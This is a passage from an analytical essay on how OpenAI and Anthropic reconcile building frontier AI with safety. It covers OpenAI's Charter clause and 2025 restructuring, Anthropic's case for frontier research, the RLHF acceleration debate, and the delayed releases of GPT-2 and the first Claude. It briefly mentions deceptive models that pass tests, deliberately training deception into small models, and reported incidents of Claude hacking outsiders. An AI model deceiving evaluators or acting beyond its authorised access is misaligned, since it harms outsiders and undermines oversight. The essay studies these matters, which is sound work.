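The 2023 statement also lists parts of OpenAI's structure that were meant to keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome. One was the Charter's clause, which OpenAI summarised as helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". That wording suggests narrower help than a merger. The others were a cap on investors' returns and a non-profit that could override commercial interests. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit's control narrowed.

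### The mission statement and the 2025 restructuring

In February 2026, reporters and bloggers noticed that "safely" had been dropped from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the deletion to the restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year. The version for 2024 kept little more than the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The watchdog site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) treats the change as part of a longer retreat from safety.

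The deletion is weaker evidence than it looks. The remaining words match the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely", although the Charter's next sentence mentions building "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI (2025) had already quoted the shorter wording in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring plans. The Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including AGI's safe development when it announced the end of its review in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

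In the restructuring, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider interests besides its shareholders'. The board decides how to weigh those interests, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains. As a condition of the restructuring, Delaware required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised that the company would publish the Charter as a description of those principles.

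Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state, but the same list of notice duties doesn't mention changes to the Charter.

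Another provision, which could matter more if the clause ever came into play, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Investors' losses could therefore count against a decision to stop competing only if the directors treated it as a business decision rather than a safety one. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security".

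### "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no promise to stop competing. A news story on index.vn called this a 180-degree shift, while Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) stressed the move from a future AGI to present questions about power. The newsletter caput, in *Their principles*, counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in its apparent successor.

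OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause and an introduction that presented the Charter's principles as the ones OpenAI uses. That month, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. It therefore had two public sets of principles, only one of which included the promise. Altman had written that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but *Our principles* doesn't explain why it leaves out the promise.

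One of the two remaining mentions of AGI is in a passage that partly replaces the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to find good enough solutions to serious problems in alignment, safety or society at large "before proceeding further with our work". This is in some ways closer to differential technological development than the Charter is, because it makes further progress depend on how well people have solved the safety problems and could apply even when OpenAI is ahead.

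Altman's promise is also weaker than the Charter's. He writes "we expect" where the Charter uses "we commit", and OpenAI would keep its models and its competitive position. He doesn't name the problems to be solved or anyone outside OpenAI who would judge whether they had been.

OpenAI continued in this direction in late 2026, proposing common rules for a race in which it would remain, whereas in 2018 it had offered to leave a dangerous one. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,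 2026) reports that they also want labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up.

### What the promise cost

In 2018, when it had no products, OpenAI had little to lose by promising to help a rival, and it has never announced that it was acting on the clause. Still, an ordinary company would hardly offer to abandon its main project for a competitor's benefit. The wording is some evidence that OpenAI meant the promise, even if it also helped OpenAI recruit researchers who worried about AI.

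Keeping the promise has since become far more expensive. Not For Private Gain reported that the non-profit's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion after the restructuring, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the body responsible for safety a reason to favour speed. This is the power shift that Patell and Guest describe, and there may have been a type shift as well. Amodei, who put the clause at the top of his demands, left long ago, and Tech Brew relates that insiders told the *New Yorker* the Charter no longer guides the company.

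Under the 2025 agreements, California can check whether the Charter is on OpenAI's website and take the company to court if it isn't, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it is watching for a project that qualifies, or what it would do if it found one. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still holds to the clause, and to describe what it has done to prepare. Answering would be easy for OpenAI unless it wanted to avoid committing itself. Publishing a list of qualifying conditions, and letting someone other than its management judge whether a project meets them, would constrain OpenAI more and be much better evidence of its commitment.

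## Anthropic's case for building frontier models to make them safe

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a much fuller argument for building frontier models than OpenAI's Charter, which explains in one sentence why OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI. It is also the clearest version of differential technological development that any lab has published. Anthropic wrote that one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate this safety work", which covers the half of Bostrom's idea about speeding up protective work. The other half, slowing dangerous work, appears mainly as a policy of not publishing most capabilities research, because Anthropic did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

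### Three kinds of research

Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Its capabilities research supplies the models that its safety researchers study. Alignment capabilities research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether that training worked, for instance by tracing the mechanisms inside a model or trying to provoke bad behaviour.

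Suppose a bank wants an assistant that never reveals one customer's balance to another. Training the assistant to refuse is alignment capabilities work, while testing whether it still refuses when a caller pretends to be the branch manager is alignment science. The training also makes the assistant something a bank would pay for, so people disagree about whether such work counts as safety research.

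### Three scenarios

Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are mostly misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would look for safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm", hoping the world's institutions would stop dangerous development. If the problem were only close to unsolvable, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

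In a forum discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee said that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the possibilities. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Yet Anthropic's research leaned towards the easier scenarios at the time, because raising the odds of success there, say from 20 to 30 per cent, seemed more efficient.

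One commenter objected that Anthropic would keep building larger models in every scenario, because even in the pessimistic one it has to build dangerous systems to show that they are dangerous. Anthropic had conceded that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which leaves little time between discovering the problem and suffering from it. The essay doesn't explain what evidence would lead Anthropic to raise the alarm or who would have to act on it, though it promises commitments of the kind Anthropic published later that year as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

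The burden of proof also seems to have moved. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The earlier rule requires evidence of safety before a company relaxes, but the later one lets it continue until it has evidence of danger.

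### The argument as premises

Anthropic's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive soon, and nobody knows how to make it reliably safe.
2. Safety researchers make progress mainly by experimenting on real AI systems.
3. Some of the most important experiments work only on frontier models.
4. Researchers cannot do enough of this work on other companies' models, so a safety-minded organisation must build its own.
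5. Such an organisation can build and pay for frontier models without adding more danger than its research removes.

Anthropic gave four reasons for the third premise, supported the fourth premise with a footnote, and didn't try to prove the fifth. It described a "difficult trade-off" in which safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

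The first premise is the least controversial in debates about Anthropic, and many of the company's critics hold a stronger version of it. To support the second, Anthropic pointed to theory's poor record in AI. Researchers long expected neural networks to get stuck in poor solutions during training, but this turned out to matter little. They were also surprised by how easily small changes to an input can fool a network. But experiments can mislead too, since a deceptive model might behave well in every test. Anthropic accepted this, and described its work on reading models' internal mechanisms as a "big, risky bet" on telling such a model from a safe one.

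### Do the experiments need frontier models?

The four reasons Anthropic gave were:

- Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
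- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

These are good reasons to study large models, but a large model isn't necessarily at the frontier. A method that needs a model of a certain size will work whether or not a better model exists, and this year's frontier model will soon be ordinary. Researchers who stayed a generation behind could still do much of the work, though they would do it later.

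Paul Christiano, who led early alignment research at OpenAI, expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. In the discussion below Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explained that the methods had needed models about a hundred times larger. This supports Anthropic's claim that size matters. But Christiano concluded that safety researchers could have waited for others to build the larger models and worked meanwhile on approaches that suit small ones.

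Anthropic has learned a good deal from small models. Its researchers found a mechanism in small language models that seems to explain much of their ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They also planned to deliberately train deception and similar traits into small models, to study these traits where they could do little harm. Anthropic said it wouldn't do this with models capable of serious damage, so frontier models are unsuitable for some of the most alarming research.

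More recent evidence supports the first of the four reasons. In 2026 Anthropic had to explain to Congress several incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In its letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but it later walked back the letter, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Researchers could not have observed this problem in a much weaker model, but such a model also would not have been capable of causing the incidents.

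The same difficulty affects Anthropic's claim that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. A forum commenter cited Anthropic's example of three-digit addition, where accuracy jumped from almost nothing to 80 per cent after a slight increase in model size. If dangerous abilities can appear like that, small models are a poor guide to large ones, but building the next large model is also risky. The commenter wanted Anthropic to stop and work out how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4 before going further. Anthropic staff, responding to a similar worry, said that even abrupt changes usually occur over a tenfold increase in computing power, though they weren't confident that this would continue. Another commenter, looking back in 2026, thought it was too late for this kind of study because improvements between generations have become too vague to measure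 as easily as arithmetic.

### Would outside access be enough?

Most outsiders use a frontier model by sending it text and reading the reply. Anthropic argued in a footnote that this isn't enough for interpretability, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which require access to the model itself. It concluded that it had to develop AI systems internally.

The conclusion leaves out some alternatives. Anyone can do all three kinds of work on a model with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), although such models are usually less capable than frontier models. A safety organisation could also work inside another developer's lab. That may have seemed unrealistic in 2023, but by November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders it had promised employee-like access. Amodei wants the law to require the same of other developers. If outsiders can do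 serious research this way, there is less need for a separate safety-minded lab than before.

Evaluators are not a complete substitute, however, because they examine models that others chose to build and depend on the company for access. Anthropic also argued that a lab needs staff who can quickly put new safety research into working systems, a skill people can hardly learn from outside. The strongest remaining version of the fourth premise is therefore that only a model's developer can decide to train it differently, even if an independent researcher can report that it is dangerous.

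### Does the lab have to sell its models?

*Core views* does not directly argue that a safety lab must sell anything, and Anthropic at first kept Claude for research. The obvious reason to sell is to raise money. In a pitch to investors leaked a month after the essay appeared, Anthropic estimated that its next frontier model would cost $1 billion over 18 months. By 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin was citing computing deals worth $500 billion. Few donors could pay that much, so a lab that accepts the third and fourth premises almost inevitably needs customers and investors.

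In the mostly critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that commercial success is also extremely useful for influencing policy. Public use also shows Anthropic how people misuse its models. Amodei reports that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, which no laboratory experiment would have revealed. However, those people could try only because Anthropic had given the public access to the models.

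Selling models also gives a company a reason to build the next one whether or not safety research needs it, because the company needs competitive products to keep its customers. In principle, a company could sell models without building stronger ones. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab could stop capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work.

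### The Race to the Top

A lab that makes its own models perfectly safe still does little to make other labs' models safe. Anthropic's answer is the *Race to the Top*, competition in which one lab's safety practices lead rivals to adopt them. Amodei gives three ways this can happen: other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented people and so put pressure on rivals, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He claims that Anthropic could in this way reduce the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", which is the right comparison for a claim about the whole field.

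When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This mechanism is plausible, and even a small effect could matter. In the worked example above, four units of safety work copied by rivals offset 36 units of extra capabilities work. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and no company that adopted one, and he is reporting on his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may cite a practice that didn't influence them, which may lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

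Similar safety policies at several labs are also weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because pressure from regulators could have produced the same convergence, as Philipp Dubach points out in his blog post *Two Anthropics*. However, CA23 concludes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This concession carries some weight because it comes from a critic who thinks the overall strategy is deeply flawed.

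Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sets off two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. The trade-off may be worthwhile if Anthropic's practices are good enough to prevent disaster. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", in which case rivals who match them have sped up without becoming safe.

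He also argues against Amodei using Amodei's own concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with that concession. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled it better.

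### Leading in order to have time

Amodei insists that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but other people defend something close to that. Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause, but argues in *Against SURA* that safety-minded companies should prepare in case nobody can arrange one. They should get as far ahead as possible, stop just short of superintelligence, and spend their lead on alignment research with the most advanced AI available. This is the strongest form of the frontier-access argument, since researchers would study the systems that are about to become dangerous.

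Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly racing. In both cases, a group decides that it is the good side and accelerates to gain time to act before the bad side catches up. The two differ if the leader really stops, but by then it has already accelerated. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. By the earlier reasoning about calendar time, a month is of little use for research whose steps must be done in sequence.

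Alexander's argument depends on the size of a company's lead, while Amodei's still holds to some extent for a company in second place. A lab that relied on both could justify speeding up whether it was ahead or behind.

### Was learning from human feedback safety research?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed safety research in the field. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Christiano, managed by Amodei, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards harder alignment methods. In 2022 the company used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months.

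Anthropic maintained in 2023 that RLHF was safety research and that later methods, including Constitutional AI, would have been impossible without it. Anthropic also argued that developers have a reason to invest in alignment work if it makes models more valuable. That is true, but more valuable models also give investors a reason to fund more powerful ones.

Christiano defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers can hardly work on difficult alignment problems before trying the simple solutions. He adds that many of the more ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought holding it back might have backfired, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and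 then scaled it up more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models combined had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. The disagreement narrowed once they compared assumptions. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected much of the extra money to go directly into AGI. If RLHF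 accounted for half of that, it alone would have brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF. Christiano cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that showed only modest differences. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. Neither example is conclusive, because the two OpenAI models may also have differed in their training data, as commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted, and the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF for Sydney was only an outsider's guess.

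Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a fair answer, but it weakens his defence, because product teams also get the technique sooner.

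Interpretability research raises the same issue as RLHF. Stanford researchers credited interpretability work, including Anthropic's, with inspiring a more efficient language model design. When a forum commenter raised this, Anthropic staff replied that they weigh each release separately and treat no area of research as automatically safe to publish. This policy is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's effect on the field by adding up the work it labels as safety.

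### The charge of acceleration

Christiano thought the better argument against people like himself was that they had helped train language models at all. Anthropic's harshest critics build on that point, regarding its founders as moderate accelerationists who sped up AI at each step while sincerely citing safety as the reason. Members of the founding team worked out the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, and they led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before anyone else caught up. Instead, OpenAI soon began selling access to it, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed for the resources to build something similar. The founders then left OpenAI and started Anthropic, which became another competitor.

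The usual reply is that somebody else would have scaled up language models anyway. Critics answer that Google and the big Chinese companies committed large sums only after ChatGPT showed that the approach made money. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without these people. But the episode does count against the fifth premise, because a safety-minded group had a lead, planned to use it for safety, and lost control of the result within months.

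Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms in October 2026 by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying a model called Mythos, clashing with the US defence department and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He argued that these far outweighed the items on Calvin's list, some of which he called ordinary business. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He concludes that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is costly.

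The list is good evidence that Anthropic gives things up for safety, but it doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic accelerates AI development. Delaying Mythos cost Anthropic revenue, but building it may still have made rivals hurry. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) adds that a company that builds superintelligence because it cannot stop the race has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force it to race. By that standard, Anthropic's support for regulation matters more than its careful handling of its own models.

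Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach suits a world in which safety problems are difficult but careful engineering can solve them, which is close to the intermediate scenario in *Core views*. If the problems are much harder than that, he expects things to look grim for everyone, including the lab with the best safety practices.

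## Holding back models and research: GPT-2 and the first Claude

A lab that believes it has to build frontier models can still withhold those models or the methods behind them. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic trained the first Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, and it has a policy of not publishing most of its capabilities research. Withholding models and research comes closer than hiring safety researchers does to the half of Bostrom's idea that calls for slowing dangerous technologies, although a lab that withholds one model can go on training a larger one.

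### How withholding could make AI safer

A lab can withhold a model's weights, which prevents outsiders from running it on their own computers or retraining it, though the lab may still let them use it through a website. It can also withhold the training code and data, which makes it harder for others to build a copy. The lab can also keep its methods secret, or even the model's existence.

What a developer should withhold depends on whom it is worried about. A spammer who can't train a large model needs the weights, while a rival lab with plenty of chips mainly wants to know what worked. A developer that fears a race therefore has to withhold news of its success as well as the model.

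The delay also has to give someone time for protective work. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, OpenAI hoped to use the delay in releasing GPT-2 to check the model for bias and prepare for misuse, while the public got used to such systems. In a *staged release*, a lab publishes a system in steps and uses the intervals for this kind of work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The lab may not get that long. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

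The lab usually decides who may study the model during the delay, as OpenAI did when it chose its own partners for GPT-2. Researchers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, with reasonable results about half the time on familiar subjects. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one remembers sitting in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Dario Amodei that it might have huge policy implications.

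OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI expected people to use such systems for misleading news, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It also quoted the Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first.

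At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. It switched to a staged release in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of GPT-2's writing and part of its training text; access to the two larger versions for selected partners |
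| August | 774 million | 50% | A legal agreement that other labs could use to share models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A model for detecting text written by GPT-2 |

### What the nine months achieved

The delay led to some useful research. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of GPT-2's better articles, as a propagandist would. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

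Detection made less progress. OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, but the one it released in November caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a website, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both machine and human writing would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones. OpenAI released the full model anyway, and conceded that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

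One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model was that its writing seemed only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. OpenAI reported that people in another Cornell survey gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the public version. But the version released in May scored 6.07. If a lab compares each new version only with the one before, it can approve a series of small steps that add up to a change it might not have approved all at once.

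Other developers did follow OpenAI's example for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large version of GPT-2, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of its own text generator, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs released its model only in a size that matched models already public. This is better evidence for a Race to the Top than Amodei's account of job candidates, because it includes both a specific practice and the organisations that adopted it. But by November, others had released models larger than GPT-2.

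GPT-2 was still only partly a case of favouring safety over capabilities, because OpenAI withheld the model but published the research. Its announcement described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. The news that scaling up worked so well was probably more useful to a rival than the weights. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, but it didn't offer to do that, and its announcement invited people to apply for jobs working on "cutting-edge language models".

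OpenAI also gave up very little by delaying GPT-2's release. The model wasn't a product, so OpenAI lost no sales, and the delay attracted a lot of attention. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, mentions a flurry of press coverage about research becoming too dangerous to release.

In April 2026 Altman called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He is probably right about the outcome, since OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, though until then the public had only had the smaller versions. The original decision still wasn't foolish, because OpenAI didn't know how people would use the model and lost little by waiting nine months. But false alarms do harm. One of Anthropic's co-founders compares them to a fire alarm that goes off every week, until nobody pays attention when there is a real fire.

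Altman added that the worry had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, the strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each level of capability. OpenAI had also released in steps in 2019, but it did so by putting out weaker versions of a model it already had, in order to delay the strongest. Under iterative deployment, releasing each stronger model is itself the safety measure, which gives OpenAI a reason to release it.

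### The first Claude

Anthropic had more to lose by waiting than OpenAI did with GPT-2. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It mentioned this while explaining that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it kept its methods secret. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

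Amodei later gave a fuller account to Billy Perrigo for *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in *TIME*. It dates the decision to hold back Claude to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that a launch could bring fame and fortune, but he worried that it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He chose further internal testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, but he added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

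Amodei was more confident in a podcast interview that NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to release its own model once another company had started that race, but he said "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.

These accounts agree, but they all come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT, when the effects of launching a good chatbot were already clear. *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET report on costly signals, accepts the company's explanation. It classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and presents the delay as an attempt to promote better norms in the industry. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, the report contrasts Anthropic's patience with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared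 to spur. Altman confronted Toner about the report. She sat on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so she had no obvious commercial reason to flatter Anthropic.

### Other explanations for the delay

Claude may not have been ready for the public. According to an automated summary of an August 2025 interview with Tom Brown, another co-founder, the first version was a bot for the workplace chat service Slack (Summify, *Anthropic Co-founder*, 2025). Anthropic reportedly held it back because the company was unsure about the effects on society and its infrastructure for serving users was underdeveloped. The summary may lose some of Brown's emphasis, but he had no obvious reason to invent the infrastructure problem, since it makes the company look less principled.

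A shortage of computing power could also have caused the delay, since chips used to serve customers can't be used to train the next model, but the evidence for this is weaker. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, another automated summary of the interview, describes Anthropic as concentrating at first on securing computing power and building training systems. It also attributes the delay to Anthropic's hesitation to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed how much potential they had. A company that hadn't noticed the size of the market would have behaved much like one holding back on principle.

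The estimates of what Anthropic lost by delaying Claude's release both assume that it could have served millions of people in 2022. Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but doesn't show a calculation. Amodei calls it "very commercially expensive" and thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. If 50 employees with underdeveloped infrastructure couldn't have served that many people, Anthropic lost less by waiting, and the delay is weaker evidence of its intentions.

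The delay also convinced many people who worried about AI that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and Perrigo found that this reputation had mostly survived while the company raised more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told him that Anthropic was essentially betting that safer technology would make more money. On that view, the lost revenue looks more like one of Quek's reducible costs, which a sender can earn back, than the permanent loss that CSET described.

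Reputation is unlikely to have been the main motive, however. In the summer of 2022, a spectacular launch was the more obvious way for an unknown start-up to attract money and staff, and Anthropic couldn't have known that a rival's success would soon make its patience look admirable. Most likely, Anthropic did fear a race, and its unfinished infrastructure made it easier to delay the release. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were. They hadn't launched a chatbot like ChatGPT either, so Anthropic's restraint was less unusual at the time than it later seemed.

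### What the delay achieved

Anthropic hasn't published a list of the safety research it did with Claude in those months. By March 2023 its safety research included Constitutional AI, tests that language models wrote for other language models, and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Some of this work probably used Claude or closely related models, and Constitutional AI later helped shape the product.

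But Anthropic could have done most of the same research after a launch. The delay freed staff time that customers would otherwise have taken up, and it prevented anyone outside from misusing the model for some months. But it also made Anthropic wait longer to see how the public would misuse the model, and Anthropic now claims that seeing this is one of the benefits of selling models.

The gain for the field as a whole depends on how much later the race began. Anthropic released Claude roughly a year after training it, but most of that time didn't delay the race, because after November 2022 rivals were responding to ChatGPT whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic could have launched in August 2022, it postponed the race by about three months, but by less, or not at all, if it couldn't have served many users before the winter. A chatbot from an unknown company might also have attracted less attention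 than ChatGPT did.

Even postponing the release by a full three months would have delayed dangerous AI by less than three months. In the worked example above, the new lab's products raise the field's capabilities work from 102 units a year to 162. Postponing that jump by three months saves 15 units of work, which the faster field then makes up in about five weeks, so dangerous AI arrives about five weeks later. Christiano's estimate implies an even shorter delay. If releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, postponing a similar launch by a few months can't have delayed AGI by more than that.

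The gain could also have been zero. Rivals may hurry if they hear about a model, even if nobody can buy it. One forum commenter guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard of a Claude demonstration. The guess is too speculative to be strong evidence, but it illustrates why keeping a model off the market is less effective against a race than keeping it secret.

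Anthropic's restraint also ended as soon as a competitor released a comparable product. A lab that waits for that to happen will never start a race, but it will join every race that others start, so its caution can last only as long as that of its least careful rival. Amodei told Perrigo that his choice was a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that don't. He wanted to change the incentives so that nobody would face that choice, but a company can hardly do that by holding back one model.

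### Keeping capabilities research unpublished

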